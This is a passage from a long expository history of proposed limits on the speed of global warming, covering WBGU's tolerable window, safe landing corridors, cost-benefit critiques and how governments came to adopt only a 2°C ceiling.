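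The council multiplied the published damage estimates by between 2.5 and 5, and its limit depends heavily on that judgement. It assumed that costs rise with the square of the warming rate and that societies can bear costs of up to 5 per cent of world product. If warming of 0.2°C per decade costs only 2 per cent, the limit rises to 0.32°C per decade, and if it costs 1 per cent, to 0.45°C. If the council was right about the damage but societies can bear only 3 per cent, the limit falls to 0.15°C. The council called its damage assumptions an "educated guess", especially the link between 0.2°C per decade and a cost of 5 per cent.

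The annex also gives an ecological argument. Ecosystems would probably have trouble adapting to more than 0.1°C per decade even in the middle of the temperature window, a figure the council took from the Enquete Commission. If ecosystems are assumed to be twice as resilient, the same window follows without any economics. But the council offered no evidence for doubling the figure, so the ecological argument is hardly an independent check on the economic estimate.

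Two years later WBGU acknowledged that its limit was looser than the Enquete Commission's. It said it had deliberately chosen generous values, so the emissions cuts derived from them were the minimum governments should make. It also accepted that science could not, in general, define a threshold below which climate change does no harm, and concluded that limits needed to be chosen democratically. This concedes much of Agrawala's objection that scientists were not qualified to decide what is "tolerable".

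### A limit that tightens as the world warms

The council applied the limit of 0.2°C per decade only while the temperature stayed well below the ceiling. It expected people and ecosystems to find further warming harder to cope with as they approached 16.6°C, much as a rise in body temperature is more dangerous for someone who already has a high fever. Its damage function for a warming world is

*S* = 5 × (*r* / 0.2)² when *T* is at or below 15.6°C

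*S* = 5 × (*r* / 0.2)² / (16.6 − *T*) when *T* is between 15.6 and 16.6°C

where *S* is the yearly cost as a percentage of world product, *r* is the rate of warming in °C per decade and *T* is the global average temperature. Setting *S* to 5 and solving for *r* gives the highest tolerable rate. It is 0.2°C per decade up to 15.6°C, and above that it is

*r* = 0.2 × √(16.6 − *T*)

| Warming above pre-industrial (°C) | Global average (°C) | Highest tolerable rate (°C per decade) |
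|---|---|---|
| up to 1.0 | up to 15.6 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 15.8 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 16.0 | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 16.2 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 | 16.4 | 0.09 |
| 2.0 | 16.6 | 0 |

The world has now warmed by about 1.4°C, so the limit is 0.2 × √0.6, or about 0.155°C per decade. Human-induced warming is 0.27°C per decade, about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, the remaining 0.6°C would take 22 years. If warming slowed to the limit at once and then followed it exactly, the remaining 0.6°C would take about 77 years.

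Graßl and colleagues specified that the limit of 0.2°C per decade applied to warming averaged over several decades. Warming is still outside the window when averaged this way. Since the 1970s it has averaged slightly above 0.2°C per decade, which also exceeds 0.155°C. They cited a rate of 0.22°C per decade for the lower atmosphere over 24 years, so warming may already have been close to the limit when they reaffirmed it.

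The 1995 statement put the current rate at only 0.07°C per decade, roughly the average from spreading the 0.7°C of warming since pre-industrial times over a century. Measured from the 1970s, the rate was already about 0.2°C per decade, at the edge of the window.

The damage function covers only the cost of adjusting to change, so it assigns no cost to a climate that has settled at 16.5°C, however different that climate is from the one people are used to. Near the ceiling, the function gives very high costs. At today's temperature and rate of warming, it puts the yearly cost at 15 per cent of world product, far above the estimates the council started from. The function is best understood as a way of drawing the edge of the window, and it is a poor guide to actual damage on either side.

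### From the window back to emissions

In 1999 Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, set out the backward calculation in full. Their model follows total carbon dioxide emissions, the concentration in the air and the global temperature. The temperature changes each year by

d*T*/d*t* = 0.087 × ln(*C* / 290) − 0.017 × (*T* − 14.6)

where *C* is the concentration in parts per million (ppm) and 290 ppm is its pre-industrial value. The first term is the warming effect of the added carbon dioxide. The second opposes it and grows as the planet warms, and the temperature settles when the two are equal.

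At the ceiling of 16.6°C, the terms balance at a concentration of 429 ppm. In the model, the ocean eventually absorbs about 85 per cent of the carbon people emit, so this concentration corresponds to total emissions of 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon. People had emitted 426 billion tonnes by 1995, which left about 1,550 billion.

This total depends only on the limit on temperature. The limit on the rate and the ocean's slow uptake determine how soon people can emit it. Even on the path that permits the most emissions, about 45 per cent of the total cannot be emitted until after 2200. The concentration can temporarily rise to 460 ppm, above its final value, without the climate leaving the window. Petschel-Held and colleagues therefore thought that relying only on a concentration ceiling could be misleading.

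To emit as much as possible by any given date, the world would have to reach the edge of the window as fast as it could and stay there. In the model, this means emitting 125 billion tonnes all at once in 1995, about sixteen years of emissions at the 1995 rate. Emissions then climb to 8.5 billion tonnes a year by 2010, when the temperature passes 15.6°C and the limit begins to tighten. Emissions then have to fall by a quarter within a year.

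Nobody proposed this as a policy. Petschel-Held and colleagues noted that the solution followed correctly from the assumptions, and that changing the assumptions was not a task for science alone. The initial burst is possible only because warming in the model starts at about 0.07°C per decade, below the limit of 0.2°C.

The council recommended a much smoother path. After a transition of about five years, global emissions would fall by just under 1 per cent a year until 2155 and by 0.25 per cent a year after that.

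| Period | Highest possible emissions | Recommended smooth path |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2050 | 475 | 370 |
| 1995–2100 | 640 | 585 |
| 1995–2195 | 865 | about 800 |

*Cumulative emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon, from Petschel-Held and colleagues.*

The council also calculated what would happen if emissions first kept growing as before. The climate would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and emissions would then have to fall by about 40 per cent within a few years, which the council considered impossible. Over two centuries, this path would allow only 2 per cent more emissions than the smooth one.

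The timetable becomes tighter if emissions can change by no more than 2 per cent a year. Petschel-Held and colleagues found that the world could then continue as before for at most 15 years, after which it would have to cut emissions by 2 per cent every year for a long time. If it began at once, it would have up to 30 years to move from growing emissions to steady cuts.

They then lowered the limit on warming from 0.2°C per decade to the AGGG's 0.1°C and found no path that satisfied all the conditions. Governments would have had to accept either faster warming or faster cuts. The 2 per cent cap on cuts was only illustrative, but it was close to what WBGU thought industrial economies could manage without serious side effects. The council believed these economies could reach 4 per cent for a time if they were also allowed to pay for cuts in other countries. Relaxing the warming limit a little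 opened up more paths than a corresponding change in the cap.

The first calculation covered only carbon dioxide. In 1997 the council used a better model that included methane, nitrous oxide and the cooling effect of air pollution. The council found that its recommended path stayed inside the window only if emissions of the other main greenhouse gases fell too. Global cuts had to begin by 2015 at the latest, but they did not, and greenhouse gas emissions have since reached record levels.

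### Fixed limits against cost-benefit analysis

Many economists would instead have used cost-benefit analysis, which means adding the damage from climate change to the cost of preventing it and finding the path with the lowest total. It sets no limit in advance on temperature or rate of warming. A little more warming is acceptable if avoiding it would cost more than the harm it does.

Petschel-Held and colleagues doubted that governments could ever agree on the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis, which include how to value human life, how to share the burden between countries and how much weight to give future generations. Governments can agree on limits without settling all of this. Defenders of this approach argued that governments had usually done so, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the limits on sulphur dioxide. Those agreements rested on fairly qualitative assessments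 of the harm, without a detailed comparison of costs and benefits.

In 1997 WBGU defended its approach partly on practical grounds. It accepted that a cost-benefit analysis would be desirable in principle, but thought there were too many problems of data and method to carry one out. It also denied that a gain of one kind can always make up for a loss of another. Better leisure conditions in one region, for example, do not compensate for the permanent loss of a vital resource.

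One of the sharpest objections came from Klaus Hasselmann, the climate scientist whose group had supplied the model for the 1995 statement. *Optimization of CO2 emissions using coupled integral climate response and simplified cost* (Hasselmann, Hasselmann and colleagues, 1996) says that a permitted corridor "hides rather than avoids the issue of quantifying climate damage costs". Anyone who uses a corridor in effect assumes that damage is zero inside it and larger than any possible cost of prevention outside it. Choosing a sensible width still requires comparing damage with the cost of cuts.

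This objection applies well to the WBGU's window. The council had a damage function that rose smoothly with the rate of warming, but used it only to draw the boundary. Warming of 0.19°C per decade was therefore acceptable and 0.21°C was not, although the function puts their costs at 4.5 and 5.5 per cent of world product. Petschel-Held and colleagues, who included Hasselmann himself, conceded that a hard limit is consistent with minimising costs only if damage rises extremely steeply just beyond it, and that nobody could yet say reliably where such a catastrophic boundary lay. They therefore presented their method as a way to narrow the options before any cost-benefit analysis, and suggested that its hard limits could be softened.

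Hasselmann and colleagues' own results also show how much cost-benefit analysis depends on a value judgement. When they discounted future climate damage at normal economic rates, the cheapest path made only weak emissions cuts and led to warming they considered unacceptable. They found paths that kept long-term warming low only when they barely discounted the damage. The discount rate therefore helps determine how much warming is accepted, much as the limits do in the window approach, but its effect is harder for a non-specialist to see.

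The IPCC's 2001 review, *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches*, treated the two methods as related. It described the window as a generalised cost-benefit analysis in which governments state how much climate change they would accept and how much they would pay to avoid it. If no emissions path meets both limits, they have to revise one or the other. The IPCC did not judge whether 2°C and 0.2°C per decade were the right limits.

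Petschel-Held and colleagues report a different objection from Hadi Dowlatabadi, that natural swings in the climate could exceed a fixed limit whatever governments did. The defenders replied that one could choose quantities that vary little, or limit the probability of a failure, as Dutch law does for floods. They admitted that the WBGU's window did not meet this standard well, because it used the temperature and its rate of change. Averaging the rate over several decades removes much of the difficulty but delays the warning.

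### What the window would cost

In *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (1997), the economist Gary Yohe estimated how much it would cost to stay within the limits, and compared the WBGU's window with a larger one. Both limited warming to 0.2°C per decade. The larger window allowed 1°C more warming in total, and its rate limit began to tighten at a temperature 1°C higher.

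| | WBGU window | Larger window |
|---|---|---|
| Further warming allowed after 1997 | 1.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Cut in total emissions up to 2100 | 61% | 34% |
| Carbon tax per ton in 1997 | $40 | $9 |
| Carbon tax per ton in 2100 | about $960 | about $235 |
| Total discounted cost up to 2100 | $17.4 trillion | $2.25 trillion |

*Yohe's results for a median emissions path, in 1990 dollars. His version of the WBGU window is slightly looser than the original, which allowed 1.3°C of further warming.*

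The cost also depended on how fast emissions would grow without policy. Staying within the WBGU window cost $300 trillion on the highest of Yohe's five emissions paths, to which he gave a probability of 18 per cent, and $1.2 trillion on the lowest.

Yohe then asked what governments should do if they had to act in 1997 without knowing which path the world was on or which window they would eventually choose, but would learn both by 2020. Aiming for the stricter window was a cheap precaution. If governments did so and later chose the larger one, the expected cost would rise only from $14.8 trillion to about $15 trillion. If they aimed for the larger window and later needed the stricter one, it would rise from $83.8 trillion to $101.7 trillion, because they would have to catch up.

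Yohe concluded that governments should start with the stricter window if the chance of eventually choosing it was more than about 11 per cent. The expected costs he reports imply a much lower threshold, about 1 per cent, which would strengthen the case for early action. With either threshold, emissions might have to stay near their 1990 level until 2020. He called this hypothesis "startling" because earlier economic studies had generally found little reason for large early cuts, even as insurance against very bad outcomes.

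Yohe attributed the difference to the limit on the rate, which restricts emissions sooner than the limit on total warming does. At his break-even probability, the expected cost was over $21 trillion, close to the world's output in 1990. He suggested reading this as the cost of refusing to tolerate rapid near-term warming. He asked whether that refusal was justified everywhere, and whether there were better uses for the money.

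Both windows include the basic limit of 0.2°C per decade, and he puts the total cost of the larger one at $2.25 trillion on the median path. The basic limit alone should cost no more than that, so his figures do not show that it is expensive. The cheapest policy for the WBGU window reaches the boundary after 1.04°C of further warming, at a rate of 0.141°C per decade. By then the limit has fallen well below 0.2°C per decade. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from the lower ceiling and the tightening of the rate limit as the world approaches that ceiling. The council had chosen the shape of that tightening for simplicity.

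## What it takes to control the speed of warming

A limit on the speed of warming is useful only if governments can control that speed. They can do so only indirectly, by changing emissions, and the temperature then responds over years and decades. In the 1990s, Dutch researchers worked out what a rate limit would mean for emissions in 2010, the kind of date negotiators were discussing. Later work identified which features of an emissions path determine how fast the world warms.

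### The safe landing analysis

The WBGU's tolerable window covered centuries, but the negotiators preparing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions cuts, wanted targets for the next decade or so. Researchers at RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, met some of them at workshops in Delft and developed a computer tool called the safe landing analysis. The user enters a set of limits on climate change, and the tool calculates an **emissions corridor**, the range of emissions in a chosen year that leaves at least one later emissions path within all the limits.

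The user also sets a limit on how fast the world can cut its emissions. Kreileman and Berk (1997), in *The Safe Landing Analysis*, describe this limit as a stand-in for economic and technical constraints. High emissions in 2010 are acceptable only if the world can cut them quickly afterwards.

In *Emission scenarios and global climate protection*, Alcamo and Kreileman (1996) found that under an illustrative set of limits, emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2010 could be 7.3–14.5 billion tonnes of carbon equivalent, compared with about 9.6 billion in 1990. When they made the limits twice as strict, the range narrowed to 7.6–9.3 billion tonnes, so emissions had to fall below their 1990 level. Because they tightened all the limits together, this result doesn't show how much of the change came from the limit on the rate of warming.

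Swart, Berk and colleagues (1998), in *The safe landing approach*, varied the rate separately. They started from the European Union's 1996 goal of keeping warming below 2°C, which they took to mean 1.5°C after 1990. When that was the only climate limit and emissions could later be cut by up to 2 per cent a year, none of the IPCC's standard scenarios left the corridor before 2010, so the cuts could apparently wait. Also limiting sea-level rise to 30 cm by 2100 made little difference, but adding a limit on the rate of warming had a large effect. Because the climate and the economy cannot change immediately, they allowed warming to exceed the rate limit for two decades.

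| Limit on the rate (°C per decade) | Decades in which the world may exceed it | Highest emissions in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 12.4 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 9.6 |

*Billions of tonnes of carbon equivalent, from Swart and colleagues.*

Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.1°C per decade lowered the top of the corridor by a third. At 0.2°C, global emissions could grow by about half between 1990 and 2010. At 0.1°C they could not grow at all, and Swart and colleagues describe the result as a cut of at least 5 per cent. If emissions in developing countries grew as the IPCC's central scenario projected, industrialised countries would have had to cut theirs by more than 40 per cent to meet the 0.1°C limit. With a limit of 0.15°C, industrialised countries could have increased their emissions by 5 per cent. Their target under the Kyoto Protocol was a cut of about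 5 per cent.

The length of the exemption mattered more than the limit. Allowing a third decade above 0.15°C raised the top of the corridor by 4.3 billion tonnes, twice as much as loosening the limit to 0.2°C. Allowing only one decade had about the same effect as tightening the limit to 0.1°C. A government could therefore have accepted a strict-sounding limit and recovered most of the lost emissions by negotiating a longer exemption.

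Following the top of the corridor also leaves fewer choices later. After 2010, emissions would have to fall at the maximum rate for decades, with almost no room to tighten the goals if new research showed greater risks. If emissions could fall by at most 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the top of the corridor for 0.15°C fell from 12.4 to 11.4 billion tonnes. If emissions followed their projected growth until 2010, no corridor was left.

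The IPCC later estimated actual emissions in 2010 at 49 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 13.4 billion tonnes of carbon. That is above the corridor for 0.15°C per decade and within the corridor for 0.2°C, but the steady cuts that were supposed to follow did not happen.

Swart and colleagues doubted that the world could sustain emissions cuts of 2 per cent a year. The low-emission scenarios they reviewed had cuts of 0.5 to 2 per cent a year. In their own energy model, spending an extra 1 to 2 per cent of world product cut emissions by 3 to 5 per cent a year, but only for limited periods and with optimistic assumptions about technology. They concluded that the limit on the rate of warming was the hardest environmental limit to meet, because power stations and other energy infrastructure last for decades.

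They also estimated how soon vegetation would adapt if warming were slower. In scenarios that averaged 0.12 to 0.19°C per decade up to 2050, half of the affected vegetation had adapted by 2045–2055. At 0.21°C this took until 2070, and at 0.25°C until after 2100. Swart and colleagues took these results as support for the 1987 figure of 0.1°C per decade, and thought even that might be too lenient. The results do support slower warming, but no scenario averaged between 0.04 and 0.12°C per decade, so the model could hardly have shown that 0.1°C was a boundary. The faster scenarios also reached higher temperatures, which makes it hard to separate the effect of speed from that of total warming.

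The IPCC's *Working Group III* review of 2001 describes a comparison of several models that used packages of limits. The strict package combined 0.10°C per decade with 1°C of warming after 1990, and the loose one combined 0.20°C with 2°C. Such packages are convenient for negotiators, but they make it hard to tell which limit is constraining emissions. Bert Bolin, the former AGGG member who had gone on to chair the IPCC, raised a more basic objection, asking how anyone could talk about a safe landing "when we don't know where the airport is". The Dutch researchers largely accepted this, saying that "safe" was subjective and that the tool was better for exploring choices than for setting precise targets.

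### Ocean delay and committed warming

Because the ocean warms slowly, the temperature lags behind greenhouse gas concentrations. In the simple climate model behind the WBGU's window, the gap between the present and final temperatures closes by 1.7 per cent a year. If concentrations stopped rising, the rate of warming would halve about every 41 years, for example from 0.2 to 0.1°C per decade. The real ocean also delays warming, although its surface layer responds within years and its deep layer takes centuries.

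Because of this delay, the AGGG counted committed warming, but it counted the warming still to come if concentrations stayed constant, which would require people to keep emitting. If carbon dioxide emissions stopped altogether, the ocean and land would keep absorbing the gas and its concentration would fall. That fall would roughly cancel the delayed warming, so the temperature would stay almost level. In 2018 the IPCC judged that past emissions alone were unlikely to bring the world to 1.5°C, although they do commit it to further sea-level rise. If all human emissions stopped at once, the IPCC expected less than 0.5°C of further warming over the following two to three decades.

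So the ocean does not prevent people from controlling the speed of warming. Margaret Beckett, then Britain's environment secretary, called the warming of the next few decades "virtually unavoidable" when she opened the 2005 conference that led to Schellnhuber and colleagues' book. Most of that warming was unavoidable because the world's power stations, vehicles and farms would keep emitting. Heat already on its way accounted for a smaller part.

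### Sulphate pollution

Burning coal and oil also releases sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. Rain washes these particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. When a coal plant closes, its cooling effect disappears almost at once while the warming from its past carbon dioxide remains, so closing plants to slow warming can speed it up for a time.

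In 2021 the IPCC estimated that particles and other minor human influences were cooling the planet by between 0 and 0.8°C. If the cooling is 0.4°C and the world removes all of it evenly over 20 years, this adds 0.2°C per decade to the rate of warming, which equals the WBGU's entire limit. If the removal takes 80 years, it adds only 0.05°C per decade. The total warming added is the same either way, so the pace of removal matters far more for a limit on speed than for a limit on total warming.

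No government could reasonably keep sulphur pollution to slow warming, because it also damages people's lungs. But the pollution's cooling effect makes any calculation of a permitted rate less reliable. Swart and colleagues assumed that sulphur emissions would stay at their 1990 level. Cleaner air has since contributed to the present warming rate of 0.27°C per decade, so even if the world had followed their corridor for carbon emissions, warming could still have exceeded their limit on the rate.

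### Peak emissions and peak warming rate

In a paper in *Four degrees and beyond* (New, Liverman and colleagues, 2011), Niel Bowerman and colleagues looked for the feature of an emissions path that best predicts how fast the world will warm. They generated 395 possible carbon dioxide emissions paths, ran each through a simple model of the climate and carbon cycle, and compared the results with measures such as emissions in 2020 and 2050 and the year in which emissions peaked.

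Peak warming depended almost entirely on total emissions. A trillion tonnes of carbon, counted from the start of industrialisation, gave about 2°C whether people emitted it early or late. The peak rate of warming depended on peak yearly emissions. Each extra billion tonnes of carbon a year at the peak added about 0.016°C per decade, and a peak of 11.5 billion tonnes a year gave 0.2°C per decade. Emission paths with the same peak rate of warming differed by at most a billion tonnes a year in their peak emissions, but by a trillion tonnes or more in their totals.

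The two findings are consistent. If a trillion tonnes causes 2°C of warming, then 11.5 billion tonnes a year for ten years causes about 0.23°C, close to the 0.2°C that Bowerman and colleagues found. Total emissions determine how much the temperature rises, and yearly emissions determine how fast.

The world now emits roughly 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide. By this rule, carbon dioxide accounts for about 0.2°C of the present 0.27°C of warming per decade, and other gases and cleaner air account for the rest. Emissions would have to fall by about half to bring carbon dioxide's share down to 0.1°C per decade. That would take 34 years with cuts of 2 per cent a year, or 17 years with cuts of 4 per cent. These figures are rough because the 2011 study measured peak rates of warming, not how warming slows afterwards, but they show why nobody can enforce a limit of 0.1°C per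 decade at short notice.

The benefit of cuts is also hard to see at first. Compared with constant emissions, cutting by 2 per cent a year for ten years would avoid about 12 billion tonnes of carbon and leave the world only 0.02°C cooler. Natural swings, such as the one that put 2024 0.15°C above the underlying trend, would hide that completely. The IPCC met the same difficulty in 1996, when negotiators asked it to compare proposals that ran only to 2010. Even large differences in emissions by then would have had little effect on that year's temperature. A government that wants to limit the speed of warming would do better to cap yearly emissions, which it can measure and influence, and use temperature as a later check.

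### Methane and the next few decades

Governments can slow warming faster by cutting methane than by cutting carbon dioxide, because methane survives in the air for only about 12 years on average. Steady methane emissions keep its concentration steady, as losses balance additions. If emissions fall by 30 per cent and stay there, the part of the concentration they sustain also falls towards a level 30 per cent lower, with 57 per cent of that drop occurring in ten years and 81 per cent in twenty. After a 30 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions, the carbon dioxide concentration keeps rising, but more slowly.

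More than 100 countries signed the Global Methane Pledge in 2021, promising to work together to cut human-caused methane emissions by at least 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. Its sponsors estimated that this would avoid about 0.2°C of warming by 2050. Spread over 30 years, that is almost 0.07°C per decade, a quarter of the present rate. No plausible cut in carbon dioxide would slow warming as much so quickly. Methane cuts could also offset some of the extra warming as sulphate pollution disappears.

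Methane cuts can slow warming only once. After methane settles at its new, lower level, the rate of warming again depends mainly on carbon dioxide. If a country cut methane so that it could keep burning coal, warming would be slower for a few decades but greater in the end.

How urgent it is to cut methane depends partly on whether the limit is on peak temperature or on the rate of warming. If a government only needs to keep the peak below 2°C, and that peak is fifty years away, it could wait twenty years to cut methane and still get most of the benefit. But it would lose the chance to slow warming during those twenty years, which matters if the limit is on the rate.

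The usual way of combining gases obscures this. Governments convert methane into carbon dioxide equivalent by comparing the heat each gas traps over a century, which spreads the effect of a short-lived gas over decades after most of it has gone. A study by RIVM found that this method tends to underestimate the short-term effect of cutting such gases. The safe landing corridors combined all gases the same way, so two scenarios at the same point in the corridor could have different rates of warming.

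### Combining a level with a rate

Several researchers proposed using both kinds of limit. In 2004 Brian O'Neill and Michael Oppenheimer, who had helped to organise the 1987 workshops, compared different routes to the same final concentration of greenhouse gases. Some rose slowly towards it, while others overshot and came back down. They found that delay and overshoot made dangerous impacts more likely, although there was limited information on how sensitive ecosystems are to the route. The IPCC also noted in 2007 that the route affects impacts along the way as well as at the end.

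Steffen Kallbekken and colleagues called their 2009 proposal "cap and rate" because it would limit the speed of warming as well as total emissions. Bowerman and colleagues suggested a version that governments could apply directly to carbon dioxide, with one target for total emissions up to 2200 and another for peak yearly emissions. A target for the rate of warming would cover short-lived gases such as methane.

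For carbon dioxide alone, the second limit, on the rate, may add little. In the 2011 study, every path that emitted less than a trillion tonnes in total and never cut emissions by more than 4 per cent a year kept its peak rate of warming below 0.2°C per decade. A strict cap and a realistic speed of cuts already ruled out a very high peak. The limit on the rate matters more when the cap is loose, when governments count on very fast cuts later, or when methane and sulphates change quickly. All three are realistic, so the case for a separate limit is stronger than the carbon dioxide results suggest.

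Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, revived the backward calculation with a modern model. They capped warming at 2°C and limited ocean acidification, the loss of Arctic summer sea ice and the rate of sea-level rise, but not the rate of warming. Their sea-level limit of 50 mm per decade is the loosest figure in the range that the Bellagio meeting proposed in 1987, and two and a half times the AGGG's limit.

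Bossy and colleagues ran the model in 1,500 versions to reflect climate uncertainty, and counted the versions in which at least one emissions path stayed within the limits. Suppose carbon dioxide emissions peak in 2030 and reach net zero after 2050, and people can eventually remove up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year from the air, almost as much as they now emit. The 2°C limit is then achievable in 80 per cent of versions, the sea-level limit in 78 per cent, and all four limits together in only 35 per cent. Without any removal, all four are achievable in 4 per cent of versions, even with emissions peaking in 2025. These figures are optimistic because they leave out economic and political obstacles and require only one successful path in each version.

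Their results also show that if emissions peak later, they have to reach net zero much sooner. For a two-in-three chance of meeting the sea-level limit, a world whose emissions peak in 2025 has until 2079 to reach net zero. If emissions peak six years later, in 2031, the deadline moves 24 years earlier, to 2055.

*The road (back) to Paris* (2025), a statement by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, predicts that warming will overshoot 1.5°C within the next decade but says that returning below it by 2100 is still physically possible. The temperature would then have to fall, and the limits proposed in the 1980s and 1990s don't cover how fast it may fall. A tree species that has spread north over a century of warming could be left in places that become too cold for it again.

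### Reflecting sunlight

The quickest way to change the speed of warming would be to put reflective particles into the stratosphere, where they last a year or two instead of the days they last lower in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines did this and cooled the world by up to about 0.5°C. In 2014 Douglas MacMartin, Ken Caldeira and David Keith simulated using deliberate cooling only to limit the rate of warming, whereas most studies assume the aim is to hold the temperature at some level. In a scenario of moderate emissions, cutting the peak rate from about 0.3 to 0.1°C per decade required 160 years of cooling. With higher emissions, it required almost twice as long.

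Such a programme would end by itself once the underlying warming had slowed below the limit, provided emissions had fallen far enough for the temperature to stabilise. It would not reduce the final temperature, but it would give forests and people more time to adjust, which was the original reason for a rate target. In Bossy and colleagues' results, if emissions don't peak until 2035, all four of their limits are achievable in 1 per cent of model versions without reflected sunlight and in 63 per cent with it. Reflecting sunlight does almost nothing to limit ocean acidification, however, because the carbon dioxide stays in the air.

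The main danger for the speed of warming is that particle injection stops suddenly. The particles would fall out within a year or two, and the warming they had offset would return much faster than greenhouse gases could have caused it. In simulations that Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira published in 2007, the world warmed at up to 20 times the then-current rate after a sudden stop. Christopher Trisos and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a sudden stop would push the typical climate velocity above 10 km a year, far faster than any tree in the pollen record spread.

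Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this risk is smaller than it looks. The cooling would fade over months, which would give other countries time to restart it, and governments could keep spare equipment ready. Their argument is persuasive for a technical failure or an attack on one site, but less so for a war or political collapse that affects every country able to take over. MacMartin and his co-authors showed that a planned, gradual phase-out could keep warming to a chosen rate.

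The danger of a sudden stop depends on how much warming the particles offset. If they offset 0.2°C, stopping brings back less warming than now occurs in a decade. If they offset 2°C, stopping could bring back, within a decade or two, most of the warming that the AGGG wanted to spread over two centuries.

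## Why limits on total warming replaced limits on speed

A limit on the speed of warming would have required emissions cuts much sooner than a limit of 2°C. Governments adopted only the limit on total warming. How they did so is fairly well documented, but there is almost no record of why they left out the limit on speed. Most explanations come from researchers writing years later or are inferred from the order of events.

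### From two limits to one

In 1990 the IPCC took over from the AGGG as the main source of scientific advice on climate. The governments that fund the IPCC let it inform policy but not prescribe it, so it never recommended 2°C, 0.1°C per decade or any other limit. National advisers recommended limits instead, including the WBGU, which in 1995 proposed limits on both total warming and its speed.

A year later, European environment ministers adopted half of that proposal, setting a limit on total warming but none on its speed. They met in Luxembourg on 25 June 1996 and agreed the European Union's position for the next climate conference (Hansard, 1996). Their conclusions, quoted by Hare, were that warming should not exceed 2°C and that the concentration of carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million. They justified this by the danger of greater warming and, above all, by "the very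 high rate of change".

The ministers may have expected a ceiling on total warming to slow it as well. By the WBGU's figures, the world had already warmed by 0.7°C, so staying below 2°C until 2100 would have held the average rate to about 0.125°C per decade, close to the AGGG's limit. But there is no sign that the ministers made this calculation, and an average over a century is a weak constraint, because warming could run at 0.3°C per decade for forty years, then stop, and still stay below 2°C.

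In 2001 the IPCC published a chart, later known as the "burning embers", that showed risk increasing with temperature. It had five columns, one for each "reason for concern": threatened ecosystems and other unique systems, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Most columns turned red at about 2°C above the 1990 temperature, according to *2°C*, a history of the target by Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011). Governments had asked the IPCC how emissions cuts would affect the "rate, magnitude, and impacts" of climate change, but the chart's only scale was temperature, so it left out the rate.

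European heads of government reaffirmed the 2°C limit in 2005, in a sentence that no longer mentioned the rate of change. In July 2009 the leaders of the major economies, including China and India, accepted 2°C. That December the limit went into the Copenhagen Accord, which the full UN conference noted but did not adopt. Governments formally adopted the limit at Cancún in 2010, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts.

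Small island states had already called 2°C too high and asked for 1.5°C, while Bolivia proposed 1°C. From 2013 to 2015, governments reviewed the limit with the help of scientific experts. The resulting report rejected the idea that 2°C was a guardrail below which warming was safe, and described the limit as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended". In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

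| Year | Who set or proposed the limit | Total warming | Speed of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | AGGG | 1°C and 2°C | 0.1°C per decade |
| 1995 | WBGU | 2°C | 0.2°C per decade, falling to zero at the ceiling |
| 1996 | EU environment ministers | 2°C | No limit, but a stated reason for the 2°C limit |
| 2005 | EU heads of government | 2°C | No limit |
| 2009–10 | Copenhagen and Cancún conferences | 2°C | No limit |
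| 2015 | Paris conference | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | No limit |

### Who first proposed 2°C

Historians disagree about where the 2°C figure came from. *Three Views of Two Degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces it to William Nordhaus's remark in the 1970s about the normal range of past climates. The economist Richard Tol had dated it to the WBGU's 1995 statement. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces it to rules of thumb scientists and economists used from the 1970s onwards to think about climate policy.

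The dispute over Nordhaus is partly about whether his use of 2°C counts as a proposal. In *On Record*, Paglia and Isberg explain that Randalls sees the figure as a working assumption for economic models, whereas Jaeger and Jaeger see it as the origin of the later limit. Nordhaus called his own method of setting standards unsatisfactory, which favours Randalls's reading. Cointe and colleagues conclude that the figure has no clear origin. Modellers routinely calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and 2°C fell within the usual range of results, so it was familiar long before anyone made it a goal.

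Accounts of the 1987 workshops also conflict. Cointe and colleagues, citing Randalls, report that the Bellagio meeting produced the first international proposal for a 2°C limit. In Michael Oppenheimer's account, the limit on speed came before the limit on total warming. His account fits better with the 1988 summary of the workshops, which recommended targets such as a maximum rate of warming.

The route from Germany to the European Union is clearer. Paglia and Isberg single out Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a physicist on the WBGU who advised Angela Merkel. Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, was one of the ministers behind the 1996 decision. Schellnhuber has claimed credit for starting the political process, and accepts that 2°C was a convenient benchmark rather than a calculated danger point. The WBGU had presented the limits on total warming and on its rate as a single window, so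 his role makes the loss of the rate limit more puzzling.

Ministers may have chosen a limit on total warming partly because they had much more evidence about levels of warming than about rates. Hare reports that they relied on the IPCC's second assessment, whose impact studies mostly dealt with a doubling of carbon dioxide. Such studies typically compare today's climate with a warmer one and provide little information about how quickly the world gets from one to the other.

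### The lack of a clear threshold

An obvious explanation is that nobody could show that ecosystems begin to fail at 0.1°C per decade. The evidence on trees supports slower warming in general, but not that specific limit. In 2007 the IPCC noted that later research had confirmed that the rate matters, but only qualitatively.

The same objection applies to 2°C. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016) that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. They found clear thresholds in some local systems but little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet.

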